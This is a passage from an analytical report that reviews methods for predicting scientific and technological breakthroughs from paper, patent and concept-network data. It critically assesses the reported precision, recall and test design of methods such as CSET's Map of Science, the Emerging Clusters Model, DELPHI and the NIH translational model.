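Six of the nine fields met the benchmark. Basic physics met it with 5 hits out of 10 and would have failed with 4. Overall, 35% of the flags were right, about nine times the rate expected from picking clusters at random.

The test is less independent than it looks. In each field, the team flagged 1.5 times as many clusters as later grew, and nobody could have known in 2014 how many would grow. The team also fitted the score's four weights to the 2013 and 2014 forecasts, so the 2014 test partly reused the score's training data. This overlap probably inflated the result only slightly, because there were only four weights and more than 160,000 cases.

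Performance also varied for reasons the team could not explain. The older model fell below 25% for forecasts from 2010 to 2012. When the team included clusters with fewer than 20 papers, neither model reached 25% in any year.

The paper doesn't compare the score with a simple rule, but its counts allow one comparison. Flagging every cluster at its peak in 2013 would have caught 967 of the 1,177 that grew and raised 4,430 false alarms, for a success index of 17%. The full score's 27% a year later looks like a real improvement over that.

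Klavans and colleagues also list their top ten computing forecasts for 2014, of which eight came true. They include the internet of things and mobile malware, both already well known in 2014. Their list for 2018 includes topics that specialists were already working on, such as convolutional neural networks, a cluster with 4,238 papers that year, and image captioning, where Microsoft published the most papers.

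### The Map of Science

Murdick had moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, which took up the method. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) applied it to 104.9 million papers from four databases, including one of Chinese-language research. They kept the original weights but replaced the change in reference vitality with a measure of how recent the citations to a cluster's papers are. They flagged the top 2,000 of the 55,975 clusters large enough to score.

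In tests on three past periods, the success index averaged 17%. If roughly as many clusters were flagged as grew, that means about 29 flags in 100 were right. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute the low score to the merged data, in which citation links are sparser and clusters less distinct. For AI clusters the index averaged 19% but ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm is partly random and grouped AI papers differently on each run.

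CSET put the forecasts into its Map of Science, a free website launched in October 2021, according to CSET's *Map of Science* (2023). The forecasts did worse in live use than in the tests. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that runs the map, reports that the model's precision was about 10%. It also reports that fewer than 9% of clusters saw extreme growth, defined by the same 8% threshold. If the true share was close to 9%, random picks would have done almost as well. If it was closer to the 3.8% in the original study, the model's picks were two to three times as precise as random ones.

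The observatory has since replaced the four-indicator score with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and reports "huge gains in predictive power". However, it trained the network on a random four-fifths of the clusters and tested it on the rest, with forecast years from 2015 to 2022 in both sets. Like Columbia's model, the network therefore learned from outcomes that a forecaster at the time could not have known.

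New topics are also slow to appear on the map. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that staff add papers to the clusters about once a month but last redrew the clusters in 2025. Until they redraw them, papers on a new topic go into older clusters.

For CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) started with clusters from the map that contained research by the US Department of Defense, then selected 17 AI clusters with high growth and many citations from other clusters. They showed these to six people with experience of military AI. One cluster, on detecting forged images, surprised the participants, who thought it could matter for national security. They also noticed that large language models were missing from the list, even though it was compiled from papers up to 2023, when these models were already famous. Probasco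 and Schoeberl attribute the gap to the delay between a discovery and the papers about it, though their selection rules probably contributed too. The participants with the largest personal networks found the list least useful.

### Europe's lists of weak signals

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, looks for earlier-stage topics, which it calls weak signals. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Software extracts more than four million terms from five years of Scopus papers and searches the literature back to 1996 for each one. It then calculates the term's "activeness", the share of its papers that appeared in recent years. For example, a term with 80 of its 100 papers in the last three years scores 80%.

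The software drops terms with too few papers and terms whose papers have little in common. Staff remove spelling mistakes and other errors by hand, and use further indicators and their own knowledge of the field to choose the final list.

The number of signals varies by edition. The 2019 edition has 256. The next, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2021), has 75, plus four groups on blockchain, RNA, neural networks and COVID-19. The 2024 edition, published under the same title (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025), has 221. It also draws on patents, but its Scopus data end in June 2023, so its newest evidence was at least 18 months old when it appeared.

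The precision of these lists can't be calculated because the JRC defines a signal as a technology that "could impact the future", with no date or threshold for success. In the 2020 list, the JRC warned that some entries may never lead to innovations but did not report how the 2019 entries had fared, although it had planned to ask experts to assess their likely impact. The JRC has also compared its text mining with expert reviews of solar and other renewable energy, which can show whether the results matched at the time but not whether either was right.

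Three entries from the 2020 list illustrate the problem, though they are too few to measure how good the list is. The JRC compiled the list in early 2021, with advice from the European Medicines Agency on the health entries. By then, US regulators had already approved all three: patisiran, a drug for a rare nerve disease, in August 2018; onasemnogene abeparvovec, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, in May 2019; and the epilepsy drug cenobamate in November 2019. The JRC therefore listed them after experts had recognized them and regulators had reviewed years of trials.

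The fourth entry, text-to-image synthesis, looks much better. Image generators became popular with the public in 2022, more than a year after the JRC compiled the list. But specialists were well ahead of the list, and OpenAI had shown its first DALL-E model in January 2021. The JRC also credited generative adversarial networks, while the best-known generators of 2022 used a different technique, diffusion.

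### APTO, the US programme to predict technology outcomes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has tried a broader approach with Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO), which it launched as a $30 million programme to find out what research spending achieves. It later announced awards of up to $51.4 million over five years to five organisations: Artemis Intelligence, Insilicom, Macrocosm, Northwestern University and the University of Chicago.

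APTO's target is closer to a breakthrough than cluster growth is. Its teams are meant to predict what a technology will be able to do, how much of it industry will produce and how widely people will use it, over periods from a few years to decades. They are also meant to estimate how investment would change those outcomes, which a growth forecast can't do.

The Chicago project has $20 million and runs from July 2024 to June 2029. According to NSF's summary of the award, the team will train a language model on papers, patents, products and news in chronological order, then use it to simulate the effects of policies on funding, competition and immigration. Training in date order should keep later knowledge out of tests on past data. In *APTO* (2025), a researcher who joined the project that September describes the team as still building its measures and models, so it did not yet have a forecast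 to score.

### Whether growth marks a breakthrough

All of these methods except APTO count papers, and a rise in papers shows that researchers have moved to a topic but not why. In an extreme case from the 2020 JRC list, the software found 106 signals related to COVID-19, covering more than 35,000 papers. The signals included "homemade mask", "videoconferencing psychotherapy" and the cruise ship name "Diamond Princess". All of them passed the test for recent activity because of the pandemic.

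Funding can have the same effect. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that the National Natural Science Foundation of China had funded 256,526 of the 355,068 papers by Chinese authors in AI clusters. A funder that large could push a cluster past the 8% threshold by changing its priorities, without any scientific advance. Rahkovsky and colleagues leave open whether funders start such growth or join it later.

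Forecasts could also cause the growth they predict. The University of Colorado Boulder (2017) identifies feedback loops as a problem with using publication data to predict discoveries. If an agency funds the predicted topics, its grant holders will publish on them, and the forecasts will look accurate whether or not the topics were promising.

Growth can also come after the advance. Klavans and colleagues give the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. When researchers found a practical way to make it in 2004, scientists in clusters on graphite were ready to use the method. Over the next several years, large numbers of scientists moved in from work on carbon nanotubes and related subjects, and many of the clusters they left began to shrink. A growth signal would have recorded this migration, which the discovery had already caused.

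Such migrations may also be too sudden for a method based on momentum to predict. *Deeper into innovation forecasting* reports evidence that most fields go through bursts in which output grows about a hundredfold in around a year, perhaps because scientists move in from nearby fields. A score based mainly on a cluster's recent growth would have little evidence of such a burst beforehand.

Small topics are the hardest to forecast. An advance can begin with a handful of papers, but Klavans and colleagues' forecasts work only for clusters with at least 20 papers a year, and the Map of Science uses the same minimum. Among the newer model's top ten computing forecasts for 2014, the five largest clusters all grew exceptionally, but only one of the five smallest did.

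Only 10 of the 877 basic physics clusters grew exceptionally after 2014. Klavans and colleagues point out that particle physics and astronomy depend on long-term investment in accelerators and observatories, which keeps their output steady. A major discovery at one of these facilities could change the field without much changing the number of papers.

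## Early warning from patents

Paper counts show where researchers are working. Patents are better evidence of whether anyone expects to make money from the results, because companies pay to file them and keep them in force. Each patent also contains claims, which define what the owner can stop others from making, using or selling.

Citations also work differently in patents than in papers. Breitzman and Thomas (2007), in *The Emerging Clusters Project Final Report*, explain that inventors cite earlier patents and papers to show how their invention improves on them, and that the patent examiner can add earlier patents that limit the new patent's scope. Examiners have no reason to cite a colleague or a fashionable paper. But an examiner's citation doesn't show that the inventor knew about the earlier work, so a surge in citations to that work may not mean that engineers are following it.

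Patents don't cover inventions that companies keep secret, such as a manufacturing process that rivals couldn't work out from the product. Published patents can also be hard to search. CSET, which clusters both patents and papers, notes that inventors have an incentive to word patents strategically, to keep competitors out and to defend their claims in court. Breitzman and Thomas give the example of a zipper described as a "separable fastener". A single innovation may also have dozens of patents, so a jump in the number of patents can reflect legal strategy rather than technical progress.

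### The Emerging Clusters Model

Breitzman and Thomas work at 1790 Analytics, the patent analysis firm that later joined the BAE team in FUSE. They avoided the wording problem by relying on citations. Their Emerging Clusters Model looks for new patents that build on older ones whose influence has recently surged. The 2007 report, written for the US Department of Commerce, describes an early version that works in four steps:

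1. **Find "hot" patents.** At least ten patents from the last 20 months must cite a hot patent, and they must make up a large share of all its citations. For a patent issued in year Y, the share must exceed (Y − 1958)/84, which is 23% for a 1977 patent and 46% for a 1997 one.
2. **Find the "next generation".** These are all the patents from the last 20 months that cite a hot patent.
3. **Group them.** The model links hot patents by co-citation. If six new patents cite A, eight cite B and four of these cite both, the similarity is 2 × 4 / (6 + 8) = 0.57. New patents that cite only a few hot patents count for more. The model merges the most similar hot patents first and stops when similarity falls below 0.5. The new patents that cite each group form a cluster.
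4. **Score the clusters.** The formula is: score = 87 × public sector presence + 43 × science index + 4 × reference index + 1 × originality.

Public sector presence reflects patents owned by universities and government agencies. The science index compares the patents' references to scientific articles with what is normal for their age and field, and the reference index does the same for all their references. Originality measures how widely the patents draw on different technologies. All four are available on the day a patent is issued, so the score doesn't depend on later citations.

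Patent 5,772,905, on a cheap way to print very fine circuit patterns, illustrates the first step. The University of Minnesota received it in 1998. By August 2006 it had 127 citations, 94 of them (74%) from the last 20 months, well above the 48% it needed to count as hot. The 1988 patent on the Palmaz stent, a tube that holds arteries open, had more than 1,000 citations and gained over 100 in 2006 alone, but it wasn't hot because most of its citations were older. Breitzman and Thomas exclude such classics because new patents that cite them are likely to be small improvements.

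The rule can also detect a neglected patent that later becomes useful, which the momentum scores in the previous section would almost never do. Upjohn's 1969 patent on minoxidil, a blood pressure drug, got most of its citations in the 1980s and 1990s, after inventors began developing hair loss treatments from it.

This does not show that the model was ahead of the industry. In 2006, the Minnesota patent was eight years old, and companies such as Micron and Hewlett-Packard were already citing it.

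Breitzman and Thomas tried more than 100,000 random combinations of weights on the clusters from 2001–02, looking for one that gave high scores to clusters with patents from the Advanced Technology Program (ATP). This US government scheme funded research too risky for private investors. They then tested the model on two past periods. Their citation index compares a group's later citations with the average for patents of the same age and class, which is set at 1.0.

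| | Jan 1997 – Aug 1998 | Jan 2001 – Aug 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| US patents issued | 205,152 | 274,200 |
| Next-generation patents | 30,814 (15%) | 74,932 (27%) |
| ATP patents among them | 20 of 66 | 53 of 107 |
| Number expected by chance | 10 | 29 |
| Citation index, top-scoring tenth of clusters | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| Citation index, bottom-scoring tenth | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The model flagged half of the ATP patents from 2001–02, 1.8 times as many as chance would predict, given that it flagged more than a quarter of all patents. Its precision is unknown because ATP funded only a few of the risky technologies of the time, so the other 74,879 flagged patents were not necessarily false alarms.

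Patents in the top-scoring clusters later received 45% to 49% more citations than average. The result for 1997–98 is better evidence, since Breitzman and Thomas fitted the weights to the later period. A typical patent gets about three citations in its first five years, so the advantage is one or two extra citations per patent. A few highly cited patents could account for most of it. Breitzman and Thomas didn't test a simpler rule, such as choosing patents that cite many scientific articles, so it isn't clear how much the hot patents and clusters contribute.

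The results also depend on the patent office. When Breitzman and Thomas ran the model on US patents, about 60% of the patents in the top 50 clusters were in computing, communications and semiconductors. On European and international patents, more than 60% were in the life sciences. They attribute this to different American and European strengths. But Pfizer, General Electric and ExxonMobil, which do most of their research in the US, had many patents in the top European and international clusters and few in the American ones. US patents also cite far more prior work, so the top clusters probably reflect the offices' practices as well as the technologies.

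Breitzman and Thomas (2015), in *The Emerging Clusters Model*, report a larger test across several patent systems. Patents in emerging clusters consistently had a significantly higher impact on later technology than patents outside them. The model defined the clusters at the end of each period, using no later information. The result doesn't show that the clusters predict better than a simple growth curve. An indicator based on them also added nothing to ARBITER's forecasts once the BAE team controlled for past use.

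Another possible marker is the patent office's decision to create a new class for a technology. Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction of Emerging Technologies*, found a cluster in citation data up to 1991 that overlapped with a class the US office created about six years later, in 1997. This is a single case.

### Correcting for a patent's age

The simplest way to find important patents is to count their citations, but this favours older patents, which have had longer to collect them. Inventors and examiners are also more likely to find and cite a patent that others already cite, which adds to the advantage. A two-year-old patent with 5 citations may be more remarkable than a twenty-year-old one with 30, but it will rank lower.

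Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, tested a correction on 6.2 million US patents issued between 1926 and 2010. They found that raw citation counts also undervalue the oldest patents, likely in part because US patents have listed their citations consistently only since 1947.

They compared citation counts with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders designed to rank web pages. In PageRank, each patent passes on half of its score, divided equally among the patents it cites, so a citation is worth more if it comes from a high-scoring patent with few references. One 1974 patent on microorganisms had only 16 citations but ranked sixth among all patents by PageRank, because it was the only patent cited by the 1980 patent on recombinant DNA, which ranked third.

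PageRank favours older patents even more than citation counts do. To correct either measure, Mariani and colleagues compare each patent with the 15,000 patents issued closest to it in time:

rescaled score = (patent's score − group's average) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a new patent has 3 citations and its group averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its rescaled score is 2.5. An old patent with 30 citations, in a group that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 15, scores only 0.67.

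Their marker was a list of historically significant patents that two other researchers had compiled by consulting engineers, scientists, historians and textbooks. The list ranges from the toothbrush to the Game Boy. Of the 112 listed patents that were in the data, 77 were old enough to follow for 20 years.

Rescaling helped most in the early years. For each significant patent, Mariani and colleagues divided its rank under each of four measures by the best of those ranks, so a measure that always gave the best rank would average 1. One year after issue, rescaled PageRank averaged 1.6 and ordinary PageRank 20.8. Ordinary PageRank took 12 years to catch up.

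But even the best measure found almost none of the significant patents early. One year after issue, rescaled PageRank put only 1% of them in the top 1% of its ranking, no better than a random ranking would. In an earlier study of physics papers, the same measure had put more than 30% of milestone papers in the top 0.5% after one year. The difference arises largely because patents are cited more slowly. The significant patents took an average of 9.6 years to receive their first three citations, while the milestone papers took one year.

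Rescaling also creates false alarms among the newest patents, where early detection matters most. Four of the top 15 patents by rescaled PageRank were from 2010, the last year of the data, and had one citation each. One of them, for a holder for optical parts, ranked first. Almost no other patents in their groups had any citations yet, so a single citation produced a very high score. As a possible fix, Mariani and colleagues suggest ranking only patents whose groups have received some minimum number of citations.

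The expert list isn't complete either. It leaves out the two 1987 patents on the polymerase chain reaction, the DNA-copying method that won a Nobel Prize in 1993, although PageRank ranked them first and second. A highly ranked patent missing from the list may be a real breakthrough, so the test can't measure precision.

### Estimating how fast a technology improves

A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has used patent citations to predict the rate at which a whole technology gets better. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, start from the finding that performance tends to grow exponentially over the long term, as computer chips have under Moore's law:

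performance at time t = starting performance × e^(k × t)

Here k is the yearly rate of improvement. Over ten years, performance grows by a factor of 2.7 at k = 10% and by a factor of about 20 at k = 30%.

Researchers had measured k directly for about 30 technologies, which cover less than 15% of US patents. To estimate k for the rest, Singh and colleagues first divided 5.1 million patents from 1976 to mid-2015 into domains, each with one function and one body of knowledge. They combined two classification systems to do this. For example, patents in both the US class for internal combustion engines and the international class for combustion engines form one domain. After they dropped domains with fewer than 100 patents, 1,757 remained, covering 97% of the patents.

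They then measured how central each domain's patents are, meaning how often they lie on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Central patents are hubs that many later inventions build on. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for a patent's age and field. Singh and colleagues take it three years after each patent is issued, then use the domain's average, X, to estimate the rate:

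k = e^(6.217 × X − 4.974) × c

The factor c corrects for fitting the equation to logarithms. Raising X from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly doubles the estimated rate. Across the 30 measured technologies, centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate, accounting for about 64% of its variation. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies with central patents improve faster because they benefit more from advances elsewhere.

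The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages networks. Performance would double every 36 years at the lowest rate and every four months at the highest. The fastest-improving domains are mostly software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods, so there is little data to check the highest estimates against.

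Predicting a technology's improvement rate is different from detecting a breakthrough. Singh and colleagues argue that lists of great inventions overstate the importance of single events, because much progress comes from a long series of inventions. A domain can therefore improve quickly for decades without a breakthrough. The rate is also roughly constant over time, so it can't show when a field changed direction. An invention that starts a new technology has no domain until about 100 patents exist. Funders can use the rate to identify existing technologies that will probably be much better in ten years. The size of a domain had little to do with its rate, so patent counts wouldn't provide this information.

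It would also be hard to test how well the method would have worked in the past, because Singh and colleagues use the patent office's current classes, which it has revised since many of the patents were issued.

### Predicting a patent's success when it appears

All of these methods need citations to the hot patents or domains they track. In *Enhancing early-stage breakthrough technology identification*, Lei and Yu (2026) instead try to use the information available when a patent is published to predict whether it will become a breakthrough, which they define as ranking in the top 5% by citations among patents filed in the same year. They studied 12,902 patents on biochips, small devices that run many biological tests at once.

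Their 11 indicators include the number of earlier patents and scientific articles a patent cites, the structure of its claims and the experience of its inventors. They trained several standard models on most of the patents and compared them on a test set of about 2,580, including 132 breakthroughs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | Flagged | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
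|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 123 | 84 | 39 | 48 | 68% | 64% | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 85 | 67 | 18 | 65 | 79% | 51% | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 174 | 76 | 98 | 56 | 44% | 58% | 0.50 |

CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had the best balance. Its precision was about 13 times the base rate of 5%. Lei and Yu then tuned its settings with a search algorithm and reported an F1 score of 0.71, but not the tuned model's precision or recall.

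The test set kept the real proportion of breakthroughs, so balancing didn't inflate these results. But Lei and Yu don't describe a date cut-off, so the model probably learned from some patents newer than those in the test set. The marker is also broad. By definition, it counts one patent in twenty as a breakthrough, even in a year when nothing important happened. If only one patent in a thousand counted and CatBoost kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would fall to about 4%.

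The strongest predictor was the number of earlier patents a patent cites. The share of new combinations of technology classes ranked near the bottom, although it is the closest of the 11 indicators to radical novelty. The most unusual combinations lowered a patent's predicted chance of success.

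## Algorithms that score single papers and ideas

A research cluster or patent domain contains dozens of documents, so an algorithm can't measure its growth until many people are working on the subject. Many breakthroughs start with a single paper, and papers collect citations much sooner than patents do. Several groups have used these early citations to score papers within one to three years of publication. Others have tried to forecast which ideas scientists will combine next, or have used language models to predict results before publication.

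### The Leiden rules for "breakout" papers

At Leiden University, Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan, in *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, started from discoveries that experts already accepted as breakthroughs, including graphene and the protein ubiquitin. They studied how citations to the original papers built up in the first two or three years and turned each pattern into a rule. They call a paper that satisfies a rule a "breakout", and reserve "breakthrough" for work that experts later confirm. There are five rules:

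- Researchers-inflow impact looks for newcomers. At least 52 new researchers must cite the paper as first authors between the end of its first year and the end of its third. The 2004 graphene paper set this threshold.
- Cross-disciplinary impact counts the fields that cite the paper. There must be more than 9 after one year, more than 17 after two and more than 24 after three. These figures come from a 2000 paper on HIV.
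- Application-oriented research impact looks for basic science that applied researchers take up. The paper must cite at least 30 others, mostly basic research. At least 49 papers, mostly applied, must cite it within 24 months, and they must outnumber the papers it cites.
- Discoverers-intra-group impact looks for work that only the discoverers' own circle follows up at first. At least 90% of the citations in the first two years must come from a core group of three or more people.
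- Research-niche impact looks for a tight knot of at least eight papers that cite the breakout and also cite another paper linked to it. In its first year, the breakout must receive at least three times as many citations within the niche as there are interconnected papers.

The team applied the rules to the 2,715,651 articles and letters in the Web of Science from 1990 to 1994. It first narrowed these to the papers in the top 10% of their field by citations in their first 24 months. It defined fields in two ways, by the database's 251 subject categories and by 865 clusters that an algorithm had formed from citation links.

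| Rule | Papers flagged, by subject category | Papers flagged, by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers-inflow | 3,544 | 3,544 |
| Cross-disciplinary | 1,276 | 13,477 |
| Discoverers-intra-group | 577 | 674 |
| Application-oriented | 264 | 60 |
| Research-niche | 19 | 8 |
| At least one rule | 4,946 | 15,074 |

The rules flagged 0.18% of all papers with subject categories and 0.56% with clusters. Most of the difference comes from the cross-disciplinary rule. Fewer citations cross between clusters than between subject categories, so the team lowered the threshold for clusters to more than 8 citations after three years. With the lower threshold, that rule flagged ten times as many papers.

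Winnink and colleagues checked the results against eight Nobel Prizes for which the committees treated work from 1990 to 1994 as fundamental. The rules had flagged at least one key paper for five of them, a recall of 63% on a very small sample. They had also flagged all 11 eligible papers on *Nature*'s 2014 list of the 100 most-cited papers ever. This second check is easy to pass, because the inflow rule flagged every paper with at least 128 citations in its first 24 months.

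Precision depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If only the Nobel work and the most-cited papers count, about 16 of the flagged papers were breakthroughs, which is 0.3% of the shorter list and 0.1% of the longer one. Even the longer list is about 150 times better than random picks, because only about 19 of the 2.7 million papers were breakthroughs by this definition. But many important advances never win a Nobel.

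The team's benchmark, an older rule by the physicist Sidney Redner, gives a more generous estimate. It selects papers by all their citations, however late they arrive, so it can't give early warning but can serve as a marker of lasting influence. With subject categories, Redner's list includes 60% of the papers flagged by the inflow rule and 74% of those flagged by the cross-disciplinary rule. It includes none of the 577 papers from the intra-group rule, which Winnink and colleagues designed for discoveries that break with accepted theory and that outsiders may ignore at first. However, none of those 577 papers had as many as 32 citations after two years, and the data can't show whether they are neglected breakthroughs or the work of groups that mostly cite themselves.

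The same three researchers gave another estimate in a 2016 presentation, *Finding factors behind potential breakthrough papers*. By that year, about 39% of the breakouts were in the top 1% of papers by citations from review articles, compared with 0.6% of all papers. About 17% were outside the top 10% for citations from both reviews and patents, and these are the clearest false alarms.

Apart from the Nobel check, all of these tests use citations to flag papers and then later citations to confirm the flags. Schneider and Costas (2017), in *Identifying potential ‘breakthrough’ publications using refined citation analyses*, acknowledge that this reasoning may be circular. They designed a different filter for papers from 1993 to 2011. Their strictest version accepts only the most-cited paper in each of 21,167 small clusters, so it would select a paper even from a cluster where nothing important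 had happened. Another version accepts about the top 2% and removes "followers", papers that are highly cited mainly because they build on an earlier success. They exclude review articles for the same reason.

A flag after three years comes long before a Nobel committee recognizes a paper, but not before specialists do. By the time the inflow rule flags a paper, more than fifty researchers have published work that cites it.

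Winnink and colleagues say that whether a breakout is a breakthrough "remains a matter of opinion" and that experts must confirm it. They didn't study papers that looked like breakthroughs early on and later failed, and their short time window excludes discoveries that the field recognizes late. The fixed thresholds may also flag more papers as the literature grows. The presentation counts 114,778 breakouts among 2.66 million papers from 2007 to 2011, or about 4%. Its breakdown by field gives only about 40,000, or 1.5%, but both shares are well above the share for the early 1990s.

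### DELPHI

Rules like these capture only the patterns that their designers have noticed. In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT trained a machine-learning system, DELPHI, to find the patterns itself. They used papers from 42 journals between 1980 and 2019 to build a network with 7.8 million nodes, which represent papers, authors, institutions and so on, and 201 million links. DELPHI measures how each paper's position in the network changes over time and learns which changes come before high impact.

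Its target is the top 5% of papers by centrality in the network five years after publication. As in Mariani and colleagues' work on patents, the measure corrects for age, so older papers have no advantage. These papers account for 35% of the total impact by this measure. Weis told MIT's news office that two papers can have the same number of citations while one reaches a much broader audience, and that high-impact papers spread "almost virally" beyond their own field.

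The main test of DELPHI used a list of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. Weis and Jacobson report that it found 19 of them, and Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021) gives the same figure. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* reported that DELPHI found pioneering papers on an experts' list, sometimes within a year of publication, but it was slightly wrong to say that DELPHI found all of them.

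DELPHI found 19 out of 20 in a blind test, a recall of 95%. But the list contains only famous successes, so the test didn't measure how many other papers DELPHI would have flagged. Neither the paper's abstract nor MIT's release gives a figure for precision.

MIT News also reported that DELPHI finds more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would miss. These figures describe recall too. If a citation threshold found 250 of 1,000 high-impact papers and DELPHI found 600, DELPHI would be clearly better only if it didn't also raise many more false alarms.

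DELPHI looks for hidden gems in only 42 journals, including *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It can therefore find a neglected paper in *Nature* but not one in an obscure journal, even though MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* presents it as a response to a funding system that favours work in the top few percent of journals.

#### The papers from 2018

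Weis and Jacobson also made a forecast that others could check, training a version of DELPHI on data up to 2017 and using it to rank papers from 2018. The abstract describes a list of 50 papers that DELPHI predicted would reach the top 5%. The supplement's table lists 53 titles, described as a "sampling", so it isn't clear how many papers DELPHI flagged or how the researchers chose these. Without the complete list, nobody can calculate the forecast's precision.

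The forecasts also came late. The model used network data from 2018 and 2019. By 2019, the median paper already had 140 citations, and 35 of the 53 had at least 100. The most-cited, on combining gene activity data from single cells, had 1,040. The journal published the list in 2021.

Some of the papers were likely to be cited often whether or not they reported a breakthrough. They include worldwide mortality statistics, a comparison of health spending in rich countries and a review of the proteins that switch human genes on and off. Others are closer to what people usually mean by a breakthrough, such as a DNA robot that attacks tumours and a system that plans chemical syntheses.

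According to MIT News, DELPHI's picks were supposed to have a high impact by 2023, but nobody appears to have published a check since then. A good check would compare them with the papers from the same journals that had the most citations in 2019, because most of the picks were already doing so well that a simple ranking might have found many of them.

### Predicting which papers reach the clinic

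In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (2019), Hutchins, Davis and colleagues at the NIH chose a marker closer to patients. They tried to predict whether a clinical trial or treatment guideline would ever cite a paper. Their model uses 22 features. One is the paper's citation rate, six describe its subject, such as whether it deals with humans, animals or molecules, and 15 describe the subjects of the papers that cite it.

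The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With data from only the first two years after publication, its accuracy was 84% and its F1 score was 0.56. Hutchins and colleagues compare the accuracy with 19% for chance, which makes the model look more than four times better than guessing.

However, 19% appears to be the share of papers that a clinical article eventually cited. If so, someone who always predicted "no" would be right 81% of the time. The table shows what the reported figures imply for 1,000 papers, of which 190 receive a clinical citation.

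| | NIH model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 840 | 810 |
| Hits | 102 | 0 |
| Misses | 88 | 190 |
| False alarms | 72 | 0 |
| Precision | 59% | None |
| Recall | 54% | 0% |
| F1 score | 0.56 | 0 |

The model and the rule of always answering "no" differ in accuracy by only three percentage points, although the model finds 102 of the papers that reach the clinic and the rule finds none. Comparing the model's accuracy with 19% therefore overstates its advantage, while comparing it with 81% understates it. The papers the model flags reach the clinic about three times as often as papers picked at random, but it misses nearly half of those that do.

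The same study includes one of the few direct comparisons between an algorithm and experts. In an earlier project, reviewers had rated how likely a paper's results were to have a substantial positive effect on human health. Hutchins and colleagues compared 985 of these ratings with the predictions of a model that used only data available to the reviewers in late 2014. The model's F1 score was 0.68 and the experts' was 0.52. But the team scored both on how well they predicted clinical citations, which the model was trained to do and the experts had not been asked to do. They warn that the experts may have recognized progress that clinical citations don't capture.

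The model depends mainly on how other scientists react to a paper. When the team gave it only the paper's subject labels, its F1 score was at most 0.36, compared with 0.68 when it could also use the citing papers. Hutchins and colleagues call the predictions "lagging indicators" because they can't be made until that reaction appears in print.

A clinical citation is also a weak sign of whether a treatment works. Trials that reported positive results or moved to the next phase were only about 5% more likely to cite papers with the highest scores than papers with the lowest.

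Some breakthroughs never get a clinical citation. The team looked up the key papers behind the Nobel Prizes in medicine from 1995 to 2018, and clinical articles had cited the work behind every prize except one. The exception was the 2017 prize for discovering how the body clock works, which was based on four papers published in 1984. Their relative citation ratios, which compare a paper's citation rate with what is normal for its field and age, were a modest 2.1 to 3.8, and none of the four reached the top 10% of NIH-funded papers. A search based only on exceptional citation rates would also have missed them.

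### Forecasting links between ideas

All of these methods need a published paper. Gu and Krenn (*Forecasting high-impact research topics*, 2024) tried to start earlier, with ideas that no one had published. They combined a network of concepts from more than 21 million papers with the papers' citation history. Their model predicted how the network would develop, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) above 0.9.

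Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, developed this approach into a model that experts can inspect more easily. Each node in their network is a named concept from OpenAlex, an open database of research. Two concepts are linked in a given year if enough papers that year deal with both (at least seven in 2023). The model first predicts whether a link will exist one to five years later, then how many papers will deal with both concepts.

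The theory is that breakthroughs often join ideas that were previously separate. Its most important clue at short range is the Adamic–Adar index, which measures how many neighbours two concepts have in common and gives more weight to rare ones:

index = sum, over the shared neighbours, of 1 / log(number of links the neighbour has)

Suppose two concepts share one neighbour with 10 links and another with 1,000. With natural logarithms, the first neighbour adds 0.43 to their score and the second only 0.14. The first counts for more because a shared connection to a specialised concept is better evidence that two ideas belong together than a shared connection to something as general as "engineering".

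#### A high AUC and many false alarms

Maillart and colleagues report AUCs of 0.954 to 0.967 in four fields: quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that becomes linked scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

An AUC of 0.96 means that a linked pair outranks 96% of the unlinked pairs on average. If only 100 of 100,000 possible pairs will become linked, an average true link would have about 4,000 unlinked pairs above it on the list. The best-ranked true links could still be near the top, but the AUC doesn't show whether they are.

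Maillart and colleagues report an accuracy of 85% to 90% in the four-field test, but they don't report precision or the share of true links in the test data. All 40 sample sizes they list are even, which suggests that they used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Precision looks much higher on such a balanced set than in real use, where most pairs of concepts never become linked (see the example in Section 1).

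The forecasts of link strength are much less accurate. In the four-field test, only 8% to 16% were within 10% of the true value. In the main test, on quantum computing, the team reports more than 85% for one-year forecasts and about 80% for five-year ones. The two tests used different data and settings, but Maillart and colleagues don't explain why the results differ so much.

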